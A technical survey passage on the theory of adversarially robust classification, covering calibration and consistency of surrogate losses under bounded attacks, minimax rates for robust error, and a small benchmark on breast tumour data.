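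Some non-convex losses pass. For bounded, continuous, non-increasing losses that meet a further shape condition, Bao and colleagues prove that a loss is calibrated exactly when

φ(r) + φ(−r) > φ(α) + φ(−α) for every α above r and up to 1.

The ramp loss, which falls linearly from 1 at α = −1 to 0 at α = 1 and is flat elsewhere, fails this test because φ(α) + φ(−α) is always 1. Shifting its graph to the right by β, where β is between 1 − r and 1 + r, makes it calibrated. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^α) also fails, but any shift to the right makes it calibrated.

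In one example from Bao and colleagues, with r = 0.1, the best linear classifier under a shifted hinge loss left 10.4% of the inputs within 0.1 of its boundary, compared with 1.2% under a shifted ramp loss. Without an attack, the hinge-loss classifier made fewer errors. They also show that convex losses can be calibrated for linear models if η(x) always stays at least a fixed distance away from 1/2, which rules out ties at individual inputs.

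### Other restricted classes of functions

In practice, training searches a limited class of functions, such as networks of a given size, and a guarantee over all functions may not hold there. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* describes Long and Servedio's argument that consistency within the class is more useful.

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) cites experiments in which some losses consistent only within a class of functions did much better than a loss consistent over all functions.

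*Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) extends the negative result to the adversarial versions of convex losses. The extended result applies to any function class that contains the zero function and, for each input, has one function that is positive on the whole ball around that input and another that is negative on it. Networks with one hidden layer meet these conditions, except at inputs very close to the origin. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that this result may explain why adversarially trained networks are much less accurate under attack than without one. The theorem does not establish that explanation, because even the r-optimal classifier can be much less accurate under attack, as in the earlier example of two equally likely normal classes.

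They also found that the adversarial version of the ρ-margin loss is calibrated for networks with one hidden layer if their output weights can be arbitrarily large. The ρ-margin loss is 1 for negative margins, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of ρ, and stays at 0 beyond that.

Calibration does not guarantee consistency under attack. For the linear functions that Bao and colleagues studied, Awasthi and colleagues prove that no continuous surrogate loss, convex or not, is consistent under attack. In one experiment, they spread inputs evenly around the unit circle and set r to about 0.71. Labels were certain on three quarters of the circle and −1 with probability 3/4 on the rest. The best linear classifier has its weight vector at 45° and a robust error of 0.500. Minimising the hinge, logistic, ramp or sigmoid loss put the vector at about 8° and gave a robust error of about 0.526, even though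 the ramp and sigmoid losses in this experiment were calibrated.

A second experiment shows how a restricted class can cause such a failure. The +1 examples lie on a vertical line segment running up from (0.109, 0) for almost one unit, and the −1 examples are their mirror images through the origin. At r = 0.1, a horizontal weight vector gives every example a margin of 0.109, so its robust error is zero. But the hinge loss keeps falling until the margin reaches 1, and turning the vector towards the vertical raises the average margin. The hinge loss is lowest at about 78° from the horizontal, where 7% to 8% of examples are vulnerable. The ramp, sigmoid and logistic losses gave nearly the same angle. The ρ-margin loss with ρ just above r stops falling once the margin reaches ρ, and minimising it brought the robust error to zero.

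### The condition for calibration over all functions

Meunier and colleagues prove that, when f can be any measurable function, a continuous loss φ can be calibrated under attack only if α = 0 does not minimise φ(α) + φ(−α). This condition is also sufficient if the loss is calibrated without an adversary, never increases with the margin, and strictly decreases near 0.

The counterexample proves necessity, and it uses convexity only to show that 0 is a minimiser. The proof of sufficiency has two cases. In the first, η is not 1/2, and the adversarial loss at x is at least the ordinary expected loss C(η, f(x')) at each point x' in the ball. If the adversarial loss is close to its minimum, the ordinary expected loss is therefore also close to its minimum at every point in the ball. By ordinary calibration, f then predicts the Bayes label throughout the ball.

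If η = 1/2, suppose that f's score is at most 0 at one point in the ball and at least 0 at another. The adversary can then bring the margin down to 0 or below for either label, so the average loss is at least φ(0). If the minimum of ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) is lower than φ(0), every function whose loss is close enough to that minimum keeps one sign throughout the ball, so its robust error is 1/2, the best possible.

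This rules out all convex losses, because α = 0 always minimises φ(α) + φ(−α) when φ is convex. It also rules out the unshifted ramp and sigmoid losses, for which this sum is the same for every α.

### Shifted odd losses

Meunier and colleagues propose a family of losses that pass, called shifted odd losses. They have the form

φ(α) = λ + ψ(α − τ), with τ > 0,

where ψ is a continuous, decreasing function with ψ(−u) = −ψ(u), strictly decreasing near 0, and λ is large enough to keep φ from being negative. The shift τ raises the loss of a score of 0 above the average loss of two large scores with opposite signs.

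The sigmoid loss with a shift of 1, φ(α) = 1/(1 + e^(α − 1)), is an example. The table gives the average loss ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) at an input where η = 1/2.

| Score α, constant on the ball | Hinge | Sigmoid | Sigmoid shifted by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.690 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.551 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.508 |

With the shifted sigmoid, the loss of the functions f_n from the counterexample tends to 0.731, while a large constant score has a loss close to 0.5. The loss of the f_n therefore no longer approaches the minimum. Any function that predicts both labels within the ball has a loss of at least 0.731.

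This protection requires giving up the computational advantages of convexity. The shifted sigmoid is also almost flat for badly misclassified examples. At a margin of −5 its slope is about −0.0025, compared with −1 for the hinge loss, so such examples have little influence on gradient-based training.

Calibration is necessary for consistency, so Meunier and colleagues' result implies that no convex loss is consistent under attack for all distributions. They conjectured that shifted odd losses are consistent, and Frank and Niles-Weed later confirmed this. Meunier and colleagues could prove only a weaker property, that if a sequence of functions approaches the minimum adversarial loss, its error against a fixed optimal attack approaches the lowest possible robust error. This property does not ensure consistency, because the unshifted sigmoid has it too. In the counterexample, leaving every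 example at x is an optimal attack, and f_n misclassifies only half of the examples under it, but an adversary who chooses the attack after seeing f_n can make it misclassify all of them.

### Disputes over definitions

Bao and colleagues originally claimed that their calibrated losses were also consistent, but Awasthi and colleagues disproved this. Calibration implies consistency only under an additional condition, roughly that a single function in the class can be close to the best at almost every input at once. This condition holds for ordinary classification over all functions, but it can fail under attack, for instance when two inputs with different labels are too close together for any function to be astute at both.

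Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness*, identified another error in the 2020 paper. Its definition of calibration compared the loss at x with the lowest loss attainable at any input, instead of at x. Bao and colleagues then rewrote the paper as a corrigendum, which keeps the main results with small changes.

The original paper allowed any shift between 0 and 2 for the ramp loss, but one change in the corrected result excludes some of these shifts, including 0.5. Suppose r = 0.1 and an input is at distance 0.3 from the origin, so a linear function with weights of length 1 can give it any score from −0.3 to 0.3. With a shift of 0.5, the sum φ(α) + φ(−α) is 1.5 for all these scores. At η = 1/2, the expected loss is therefore the same for a vulnerable score of 0.05 and a safe score of 0.3.

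The earlier of the two papers by Awasthi and colleagues requires a calibrated loss to have a single tolerance that works for all inputs and all values of η. *A Finer Calibration Analysis* lets the tolerance vary with both. This condition is easier to satisfy, so the paper's proof that convex losses still fail to meet it is a stronger result.

The remaining difference is in how the papers treat a score of exactly 0. Bartlett and colleagues count it as a prediction of −1 and say the choice "is not important". Meunier and colleagues count it as a prediction of +1. Both papers by Awasthi and colleagues count it as an error whatever the label.

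Meunier and colleagues object that this last convention makes convex losses fail even without an adversary. At a single input with η = 1/2, a score of 0 minimises every convex loss. If a score of 0 always counts as an error, its error rate is 1, while the best possible rate is 1/2. No convex loss would then be consistent, which contradicts the standard theorem. A proof that relies on counting a score of 0 as an error therefore does not show that the adversary causes the failure.

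The convention for classifying a score of 0 matters for Awasthi and colleagues' general theorems on convex losses, which assume that the class contains the zero function or a function with score 0 at a suitable input. If 0 counts as a fixed label, the zero function is optimal at a tie and is no longer a counterexample. Even then, Meunier and colleagues prove the same conclusion for many classes, namely those that contain all constant functions and, on some ball, functions arbitrarily close to 0 that take both signs. Linear functions w·x + b with weights of any length meet this condition.

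Bao and colleagues' negative result holds under every convention for counting a score of 0. Their weight vectors have length 1, so a function with score 0 at x has scores from −r to r within the ball and predicts both labels there. The counterexample with f_n never uses a score of 0. The convention also doesn't affect the losses that pass Meunier and colleagues' test, because at a tie every function close to the minimum has either strictly positive or strictly negative scores throughout the ball.

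## When minimising a training loss does lead to the optimal robust classifier

The condition that Meunier and colleagues found for calibration also determines whether a loss is consistent. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that minimising any loss that meets it leads to the lowest possible robust error on every distribution, as long as the learner can choose any measurable function. Convex losses never meet the condition, but minimising them still works on many distributions. Whether it works on a given distribution depends largely on whether the r-optimal classifier is unique.

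### The consistency theorem

Let C*(η) be the lowest expected loss that any score can achieve at an input with a given η. The theorem covers losses that are continuous and non-negative, never increase with the margin, and tend to 0 for large margins. Such a loss is consistent under attack for every distribution if and only if

C*(1/2) < φ(0).

The left side is the least value of (φ(α) + φ(−α))/2 over all scores α, so when the two labels are equally likely, some score must have a strictly lower expected loss than a score of 0.

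| Loss | φ(0) | C*(1/2) | Consistent under attack for every distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1 | 0.731 | 0.5 | yes |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | no |
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |

Under the ρ-margin loss, a score of ρ or more has loss 0 if the label is +1 and 1 if it is −1, so its expected loss is 1/2 when the two labels are equally likely. A score of 0 has loss 1 with either label. The value of ρ doesn't matter here, because a learner that can choose any function can multiply its scores by any constant.

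Frank later found a matching condition for the case without an adversary, where a loss is consistent exactly when C*(η) < φ(0) for every η other than 1/2. For the hinge loss, C*(η) is twice the smaller of η and 1 − η, which is below φ(0) = 1 everywhere except at η = 1/2. With an adversary, the value at η = 1/2 also matters.

### Why the condition is enough

The proof replaces the adversary, who responds to each function, with an attack fixed in advance. Such an attack moves every example by at most r and so turns the data distribution into a different one, on which the learner faces an ordinary problem. No function can have a lower adversarial loss than the lowest ordinary loss on the attacked data. The best attack makes the two equal:

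lowest adversarial loss of any function = highest value, over all attacks, of the lowest ordinary loss on the attacked data.

The same duality holds for errors as well as losses. Frank also proved that every attack optimal for the surrogate loss is optimal for the robust error, so a single attack can serve for both.

Let f_n be a sequence of functions whose adversarial loss approaches its minimum, and fix an attack that is optimal for the loss.

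1. The adversarial loss of f_n is at least its ordinary loss on the attacked data, which is at least the lowest ordinary loss there. By duality, this last value is the minimum that the adversarial loss approaches, so both gaps tend to zero. In the limit, f_n therefore minimises the ordinary loss on the attacked data, and no other attack raises its loss further.
2. The condition C*(1/2) < φ(0) also makes the loss consistent without an adversary. The error of f_n on the attacked data therefore approaches the lowest possible error there, which equals the lowest possible robust error.
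3. An adversary who responds to f_n might still cause more errors than the fixed attack. But if C*(1/2) < φ(0), there is a distance c such that all scores between −c and c raise the expected loss by at least a fixed amount above its minimum, whatever η is. By step 1, hardly any attacked inputs can have such scores. If a +1 example has a score above c after the fixed attack, an adversary who could turn it into an error would raise its loss from below φ(c) to at least φ(0). Step 1 rules this out for all but a vanishing share of examples, and the same argument applies to −1 examples.

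The weaker property that Meunier and colleagues proved corresponds to step 2. Step 3 fails in their one-point counterexample because all the scores are 1/n or −1/n.

### When convex losses succeed

A loss that fails on even one distribution does not meet the theorem's requirement. Frank therefore examined individual distributions for losses with C*(1/2) = φ(0), which include all convex losses. If the inputs have a density and the loss is consistent without an adversary, it is also consistent under attack for that distribution exactly when the r-optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

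The probability of a tie after an attack links the two properties. Let η*(x) be the probability of label +1 at x in the attacked data, so that a tie is a point where η* = 1/2. If the inputs have a density, the r-optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when ties have total probability zero under some optimal attack. In that case, Step 3 also works for convex losses, because scores near 0 raise the expected loss above its minimum wherever η* is not 1/2.

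If the optimum is not unique, some region between the smallest and largest optimal +1 regions is not optimal. If the tied points in this region have a score of 1/n and the other tied points have a score of −1/n, the surrogate loss tends to its minimum as n grows, but the robust error stays at this region's value, which is above the minimum.

The earlier example in which η jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at 0.5 shows how large the difference can be. At r = 0.1, every threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 is r-optimal, with a robust error of 0.28. One optimal attack pairs the −1 examples between 0.3 and 0.5 with the +1 examples 0.2 to their right and moves both to their midpoint, creating ties between 0.4 and 0.6. Let f_n have score −1 below 0.4, +1 above 0.6, and in between, 1/n at rational numbers and −1/n at irrational ones.

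| Function | Hinge loss under attack | ρ-margin loss under attack (ρ = 1) | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.5, with scores −1 and +1 | 0.560 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| f_n with n = 10 | 0.596 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| f_n with n = 1,000 | 0.560 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

By duality, the lowest hinge loss under attack is twice the lowest robust error, or 0.56. The functions f_n approach this minimum, but their robust error is 0.46 rather than the lowest possible 0.28. Their ρ-margin loss stays 0.18 above its minimum, so minimising that loss would rule them out.

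Changing the cut-off to 1/n would make the classifier from f_n r-optimal. It would then predict +1 only where the score exceeds 1/n, which puts its boundary at 0.6. Frank notes that Li and Telgarsky (2023) proved a guarantee for convex losses when the learner can also choose the cut-off.

The failure in this example depends on an exact balance. If η is 0.85 instead of 0.9 on the right, the r-optimal boundary is at 0.6 and is unique, so the hinge loss is consistent. In the narrow-interval example, two different optima tie only at r = 0.01875. Frank also observed in other examples on a line that uniqueness often fails at only a few radii when the classes have unequal sizes, but there is still no general explanation.

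### Normal distributions and higher dimensions

For the two equally likely normal classes with means ±1, the r-optimal classifier is unique only when r < 1, so the hinge and logistic losses are consistent at exactly these radii. When r ≥ 1, a function that alternates between 1/n and −1/n over short distances approaches the minimum of any convex loss as n grows, even though its robust error is 1.

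If the classes have the same mean but different standard deviations, the optimum is unique at every radius, so these losses are always consistent. Suppose the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1 for label −1 and 2 for label +1. The r-optimal classifier predicts −1 on an interval around 0, and the balance condition gives its ends:

| r | Interval with prediction −1 | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|
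| 0 | −1.36 to 1.36 | 0.339 |
| 0.5 | −2.35 to 2.35 | 0.455 |
| 1 | −3.57 to 3.57 | 0.494 |

The optimal robust error approaches 1/2 as r grows but never reaches it. Both constant classifiers have an error of exactly 1/2, so they are never optimal.

Frank's theorem holds in any number of dimensions. Uniqueness is harder to check in more than one, but it is enough to find a single optimal attack that creates no ties. For two equally likely normal classes with the same covariance, the attack that Bhagoji and colleagues found shifts each class by a constant. If the attack radius is too small to make the two means meet, the attacked classes tie only on a hyperplane, which has probability zero, so convex losses are consistent for these distributions. In the earlier example with one strong feature and 100 weak ones, minimising such a loss therefore leads to the same robust error as thresholding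 the strong feature.

For most other distributions in higher dimensions, nobody has a general method. Kim and Kwon also obtain a unique robust classifier in any dimension, under the conditions that make their dual solution unique. Their result applies to a gradual penalty on distance, while Frank's theorem concerns a fixed radius, so one cannot combine the two directly.

If some classifier has zero robust error, no attack can create ties, and every loss that is consistent without an adversary is also consistent under attack. This result does not require the data distribution to have a density, and it covers all r-separated distributions.

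### How much a small excess loss guarantees

Consistency describes only the limit as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum. If training stops before reaching that minimum, we need a bound on the excess robust error (the robust error minus its minimum) in terms of the excess loss (the surrogate loss minus its minimum).

Frank and Niles-Weed prove that the excess robust error is never larger than the excess loss for the ρ-margin loss. This loss is 1 whenever the prediction is wrong, so its average under attack is at least the robust error. Its C*(η) is the smaller of η and 1 − η, the same as for classification error, so by duality the minimum average loss under attack equals the minimum robust error. Subtracting this common minimum from both sides of the inequality gives the bound.

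Frank extended such bounds to other losses. Suppose that some attack that is optimal for the surrogate loss keeps η* at least a away from 1/2 at almost every attacked input, and that C*(1/2 − a) < φ(0). Then

excess robust error ≤ K · excess loss, with K = (3 + √5) / (2(φ(0) − C*(1/2 − a))).

For losses that meet the consistency condition, *a* can be 0, so the bound holds for every distribution. For convex losses, *a* must be positive, and *K* grows without limit as *a* approaches 0.

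| Loss | a | K |
|---|---|---|
| ρ-margin | 0 | 5.2 |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1 | 0 | 11.3 |
| Sigmoid shifted by 0.1 | 0 | 105 |
| Hinge | 0.25 | 5.2 |
| Logistic | 0.25 | 20.0 |

The direct argument for the ρ-margin loss gives a constant of 1 instead of 5.2, so the general constant is not the best possible. The sigmoid values show that a small shift is enough for consistency but gives a weak guarantee.

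The value a = 0.25 applies, for instance, when inputs lie on two intervals at least 2r apart, with η = 1/4 on one and η = 3/4 on the other. The adversary gains nothing by moving examples, so leaving them in place is an optimal attack. However, clear labels in the original data do not ensure clear labels after an attack. In the example with the jump, η is always 0.4 away from 1/2, but the optimal attack creates ties.

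If the lowest robust error is zero, the robust error is at most the adversarial loss divided by φ(0). For example, if the adversarial logistic loss is 0.01, the robust error is at most about 0.0144.

Frank's most general bound covers convex losses whenever ties have probability zero, even if η* comes arbitrarily close to 1/2. It depends on H(z), a concave upper bound on the probability that η* is within z of 1/2. For two equally likely normal classes with standard deviation σ and means a distance m apart, where m is at most √2·σ, Frank shows that

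H(z) ≤ 16σ²z/(m − 2r).

The bound gets worse as r approaches m/2, the radius at which uniqueness fails, but it is weak well before that. With σ = 1, m = 1 and r = 0.25, an excess hinge loss of one in a million allows an excess robust error of about 0.11. Frank attributes a factor of 6 in the formula to the method of proof and leaves open how far the bound can be improved.

### Limited classes of functions

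Awasthi and colleagues state in their abstract that no continuous surrogate loss is consistent under attack without assumptions on the distribution, but their proof covers only linear functions w·x with a weight vector of length 1, and it compares robust error with the lowest value in that class. Frank and Niles-Weed's theorem allows all measurable functions, so the proof does not contradict it. The papers also treat a score of 0 differently, but this does not explain the difference in their results. The ρ-margin loss is 1 at a score of 0 for both labels, so its bound over all functions holds under either convention.

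The difference in function classes matters because the duality argument relies on the learner being able to choose the best score at each attacked input separately. With a linear function, choosing the direction of w determines all the scores at once. A direction that lowers the average loss may leave more examples open to attack.

Awasthi and colleagues prove that calibrated losses are consistent within a limited class of functions if some function in the class has zero robust error and some function in it achieves the lowest ordinary surrogate loss of any function. One example is the adversarial ρ-margin loss for networks with one hidden layer and unlimited output weights. The first condition is not enough on its own. In their experiment with two line segments, the calibrated ramp loss failed even though some linear function had zero robust error, and no linear function reached the lowest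 possible ramp loss.

For some classes, the learner does not have to simulate an adversary. One such class consists of the functions max(w·x, 0) + b, where w has length 1. Moving an input by r changes the score by at most r, so every example with a margin above r stays correctly classified. If ρ > r, an example with a margin of at most r has an ordinary ρ-margin loss of at least 1 − r/ρ. The robust error is therefore at most the ordinary ρ-margin loss divided by 1 − r/ρ. With r = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, it is at most twice the loss. If some function in the class has zero loss, minimising the ordinary loss brings the robust error to zero.

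*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* gives bounds on excess robust error within a class. The bounds for the adversarial ρ-margin loss cover linear functions and networks with one hidden layer. Only trivial bounds are possible for the adversarial versions of convex losses and the sigmoid loss. The non-trivial bounds include an extra term, which depends on the loss and arises because no single function in the class is best at every input. This term can stay positive for linear functions, so the bounds do not contradict the negative result for that class.

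### From the theory to actual training

The consistency theorem concerns averages over the true distribution, whereas training uses a sample. Minimising the adversarial ρ-margin loss on a sample over all functions gives a classifier with the lowest possible robust error on that sample, as does applying nearest neighbours after adversarial pruning. The last step of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's proof for pruning holds for any learning algorithm, so minimising this loss is also r-consistent under their assumptions.

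Convex losses lack this guarantee because a sample has no density. Two examples with different labels create a tie if they are within 2r of each other and conflict with no others, as the inputs at −0.1 and 0.1 did earlier. A function with a nearly minimal hinge loss can then be wrong on both under attack. Frank leaves open how the bounds on excess loss combine with the number of examples needed to estimate the loss.

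The theory also assumes that the learner can find the largest loss within distance r of each example. For linear functions, a formula gives this loss exactly. Awasthi and colleagues note that finding the worst change to an input is difficult even for networks with one hidden layer. Adversarial training usually searches for this change with a few gradient steps, which may miss it and underestimate the loss. For example, suppose a function has score ρ everywhere except at isolated points, where its score is −ρ. If every +1 example has such a point within distance r, the function is wrong on all of these examples under attack. But if the search misses those points, it will find a ρ-margin loss of zero on those examples.

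Finally, a consistent loss may be hard to minimise. The shifted sigmoid is almost flat for badly misclassified examples. The ρ-margin loss is flat for all negative margins, so an example that is already misclassified under attack usually contributes nothing to the gradient of this loss. Neither loss is convex, so training can stop at a function whose loss is far from the minimum. Consistency guarantees nothing about the robust error of such a function.

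## How fast robust error can fall with more data

The guarantees for pruned nearest neighbours and for consistent losses hold only in the limit of infinite data. For finite samples, *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* proves that, under smoothness conditions, the best achievable robust error exceeds the Bayes error by a term that shrinks as the training set grows, plus a term that depends on the radius r but not on the amount of data.

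### Ordinary errors and inputs near the boundary

Let B_r(f) be the probability that f predicts both labels within distance r of an input. For the Bayes classifier, B_r is m from the earlier bound on lost accuracy.

Let E_r(f) be the robust error of f minus the Bayes error, so that E_0(f) is the ordinary excess error. The previous section measured excess from the lowest possible robust error, which is a higher benchmark. For every classifier and every distribution,

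½ (E_0(f) + B_r(f)) ≤ E_r(f) ≤ E_0(f) + B_r(f).

The proof proceeds one input x at a time. Let Δ = |η(x) − 1/2|, so the Bayes classifier errs at x with probability 1/2 − Δ.

- If f predicts a single label within r of x, the adversary can change nothing. The excess at x is then the ordinary excess, and x adds nothing to B_r(f), so both inequalities hold.
- If f predicts both labels within r of x, it always errs under attack. The excess at x is 1 − (1/2 − Δ) = 1/2 + Δ, which is at most 1, the amount that x contributes to B_r(f). The ordinary excess at x is at most 2Δ, so half of the sum is at most (2Δ + 1)/2, which again equals 1/2 + Δ.

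Averaging over all inputs gives the result.

For example, let inputs be uniform on [0, 1] with η(x) = x. The Bayes classifier is a threshold at 1/2, with a standard error of 0.25. At r = 0.1, a fifth of the inputs are within 0.1 of the threshold, so B_r = 0.2. The robust error is 0.36, which is 0.11 more than the standard error. This excess lies between 0.1 and 0.2.

B_r(f) depends only on f and on where inputs occur, whereas the second term in Bungert and colleagues' perimeter formula also depends on the labels. This makes B_r(f) easier to bound, but using it introduces a factor of two.

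### Smoothness and margin

How well a classifier can do depends on how quickly η changes and how often it is close to 1/2, and the theory describes each with one number.

The smoothness β limits how quickly η can change. For β ≤ 1, |η(x) − η(x')| is at most a constant times ‖x − x'‖^β. For β > 1, η has bounded derivatives up to order k, the largest whole number below β, and its order-k derivatives satisfy the same condition with exponent β − k.

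The margin exponent α limits how many inputs have ambiguous labels. The probability that η(X) is within t of 1/2 must be at most a constant times t^α. In the example with η(x) = x, this probability is 2t, so α = 1. If |η(x) − 1/2| instead grows as the square of the distance from the boundary, more inputs are ambiguous and α = 1/2.

Inputs must also fill the d-dimensional unit cube, with a density that stays between two positive constants. This rules out distributions with gaps between the classes, which many of the earlier results relied on. Finally, αβ must be at most d, and α·min(β, 1) must be at most 1. If α·min(β, 1) exceeds 1, η cannot cross 1/2 inside the cube, and a constant classifier is optimal at every radius.

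### The best possible rate

The minimax rate is the expected excess error of the best learning rule on the distribution in this class that is worst for it. Up to constant factors, it is

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ψ(r).

The first term is the classical rate for ordinary classification. The second is the cost of the attack, and its form depends on α and β:

| Condition | ψ(r) | Example | ψ(0.0001) in the example |
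|---|---|---|---|
| αβ < 1 | r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) | β = 1, α = 1/2 | 0.0010 |
| αβ = 1 and β > 1 | r·ln(e/r) | β = 2, α = 1/2 | 0.0010 |
| αβ > 1, or αβ = 1 and β ≤ 1 | r | β = 1, α = 1 | 0.0001 |

A boundary of fixed length adds robust error proportional to r, as in the perimeter formula. When αβ is below 1, η can cross 1/2 so often that the boundary's measured length grows at finer scales, and the added error is then much larger than r.

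The dimension d affects only the first term. For α = β = 1, a million examples reduce that term to about 0.0001 in one dimension but only to 0.1 in ten. In ten dimensions, ignoring constants, limited data therefore matters more than the attack until r reaches about 0.1.

### A classifier that attains the rate

The rule that achieves this rate divides the cube into cells of side h and fits a polynomial to the labels in each cell by least squares. With the labels coded as 0 and 1, the polynomial estimates η, and the classifier predicts +1 where the estimate is at least 1/2.

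For ordinary accuracy, the best cell width is of order n^(−1/(2β+d)). Smaller cells follow η more closely but contain fewer examples, so their estimates are noisier.

An adversary gives a further reason to use large cells. For β ≤ 1, the boundary usually passes only through cells where η is within about h^β of 1/2. By the margin condition, these cells have a total probability of at most order h^(αβ), so there are at most about h^(αβ−d) of them. The boundary inside a cell has an area of order h^(d−1), and the adversary can reach it from a strip of width r around it. Multiplying these three quantities gives

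B_r(f) of order r·h^(αβ−1).

If αβ < 1, this grows as h shrinks, because finer cells produce more boundary. The error from approximating η within cells, of order h^(β(1+α)), falls as h shrinks. The two are equal at h = r^(1/(β+1)), so the rule sets h to the larger of this width and n^(−1/(2β+d)). With β = 1 and r = 0.01, the cells should be at least about 0.1 wide, ten times the attack radius.

### Erase or retain

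The proof that no rule can do better uses distributions in which η crosses 1/2 many times. Consider an interval with a length of order h on which η is above 1/2 by about h^β in one part and below it by the same amount in another. A classifier has two options:

- It can erase the detail by predicting one label throughout the interval. It is then wrong about one of the parts, which costs about h·h^β = h^(β+1) in ordinary error.
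- It can retain the detail by predicting both labels. The interval then contains a boundary, and inputs within r of it are vulnerable, which costs about r.

Each such interval therefore increases the robust error by at least the smaller of h^(β+1) and r. When h = r^(1/(β+1)), both quantities equal r, so the increase is about r either way.

The margin condition limits how many of these intervals a distribution can contain. Their total length can be about h^(αβ), so there are about h^(αβ−1) of them. For β = 1, α = 1/2 and r = 0.0001, there are ten intervals of length 0.01. Each adds about 0.0001 to the error, and the total of 0.001 matches ψ(r).

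The logarithm in the second case of the table comes from a function that oscillates near a single point, completing one oscillation each time the distance to that point halves. About log(1/r) of these oscillations are wide enough to add r each to the robust error. Such a function exists only for β > 1. If αβ = 1 and β ≤ 1, η must stay within about h^β of 1/2 for a distance h around every crossing, and the margin condition then allows only a bounded number of crossings on a line.

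### Different smoothness in different directions

The general theorem allows η to have a different smoothness β_j along each coordinate. The statistical term then depends on the harmonic mean of the β_j, and the attack term depends on the smallest of them.

Suppose d = 2, α = 1 and both coordinates have smoothness 1/2. The statistical term is n^(−1/3) and the attack term is r^(2/3). If the smoothness of the second coordinate rises to 2, the harmonic mean of the two smoothness values rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the statistical term improves to n^(−4/9). The attack term is still r^(2/3), because the adversary can move inputs along the first coordinate, which is still rough.

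The optimal cells are also narrower along rough coordinates than along smooth ones. In a simulation with one rough and one linear coordinate and 200 to 600 examples, choosing the two widths separately gave lower robust error than square cells at small radii and similar error at large radii.

### The part that data cannot remove

The excess over the Bayes error has two parts:

E_r(f) = (L_r(f) − min L_r) + (min L_r − Bayes error).

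A learner can reduce the first part by approaching an r-optimal classifier. The second part comes from the adversary and remains even for a learner who knows η exactly. In the example with η(x) = x and r = 0.1, the threshold at 1/2 is r-optimal, so the whole excess of 0.11 is unavoidable. For the worst distributions in the class, the unavoidable part is of order ψ(r), the same order as the full attack term.

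The rate is therefore most informative when r is small enough that ψ(r) does not dominate the statistical term. At a fixed r, ψ(r) dominates as the sample grows, and the theorem no longer shows how fast a rule approaches the r-optimal classifier. A rate of convergence to A*_r, the target of r-consistency, would need a separate analysis.

### A budget for ordinary error

A learner may want robustness without giving up too much ordinary accuracy. Suppose that the expected ordinary excess error must stay below a budget ε for every distribution in the class. The budget has to be at least a constant times the statistical term, since no rule can meet a smaller one. For equal smoothness β ≤ 1 and αβ < 1, the statistical term stays the same and the attack term becomes:

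| Budget ε | Attack term |
|---|---|
| at most r^(β(1+α)) | r^(αβ) |
| between the other two ranges | r·ε^(−(1−αβ)/(β(1+α))) |
| more than r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) | r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)), the same as without a budget |

A tight budget forces the classifier to retain small details, and each one adds boundary that the adversary can exploit. The added robust error stops rising at order r^(αβ) because inputs within r of the Bayes boundary have η within about r^β of 1/2, and the margin condition limits the probability of such inputs to order r^(αβ).

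Take d = 1, β = 1, α = 1/2 and r = n^(−1/2). The best rule under attack uses cells of width r^(1/2) = n^(−1/4), whereas the best ordinary accuracy requires cells of width n^(−1/3). The table gives the resulting orders of magnitude, with their values for a million examples in brackets (constants ignored):

| Aim | Ordinary excess error | Excess error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest robust error | n^(−3/8) (0.0056) | n^(−3/8) (0.0056) |
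| Lowest robust error with an ordinary excess of order n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) (0.001) | n^(−1/3) (0.01) |

No rule can achieve both the best ordinary rate and the best robust rate over this class. The same conflict occurs whenever αβ < 1, β ≤ 1 and r shrinks to zero more slowly than n^(−(β+1)/(2β+d)). It is mild in this example, where the budget raises the robust excess by a factor of order n^(1/24). The value of n^(1/24) is about 1.8 for a million examples and doubles only when the sample grows 17 million times larger. At realistic sample sizes, the constants omitted from these rates could easily have a larger effect.

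As predicted, the excess error under attack in a simulation with 3,000 examples was nearly constant at first as the budget increased, then fell, then levelled off. The simulation used the true η to choose the best classifier for each budget, so a learner with only the data might do worse.

### Choosing the cell widths from data

The best cell widths depend on the smoothness of η, which is unknown in practice. The adaptive version of the rule chooses them by validation:

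1. Set aside about n/ln n examples, or roughly 1,090 out of 10,000.
2. Fit a classifier to the remaining examples for each combination of widths that are powers of 1/2 and at least r.
3. Keep the classifier with the lowest robust error on the examples set aside.

There are only about (log n)^d combinations, so a small validation set is enough to compare them. If α times the harmonic mean of the β_j is below d, this procedure achieves the minimax rate without needing α or β as inputs, though it does need r.

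The practical version, ALPHA, repeats the procedure on several random splits of the data and takes a majority vote. In a simulation with 400 examples, validating on robust error instead of ordinary error greatly reduced the share of inputs near the boundary at larger radii and raised ordinary excess error only modestly.

### A test on breast cancer data

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* also compares ALPHA with four other methods on 569 breast tumours, of which 357 are benign and 212 malignant. The inputs are three measurements of cell nuclei from digitised images: average texture, "worst" area and "worst" smoothness. Each of 100 random splits uses 80% of the cases for training. The experiment replaces each measurement with its rank in the training data, scaled to between 0 and 1, and the adversary changes these scaled values.

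All five methods trained at r = 0.08. The table gives their test errors, averaged over 17 attack radii from 0 to 0.08:

| Method | Mean test error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| ALPHA | 0.0635 | 0.0017 |
| Adversarial training of a neural network | 0.0679 | 0.0018 |
| TRADES, which also penalises predictions that change under attack | 0.0701 | 0.0019 |
| Nearest neighbours after adversarial pruning | 0.0892 | 0.0022 |
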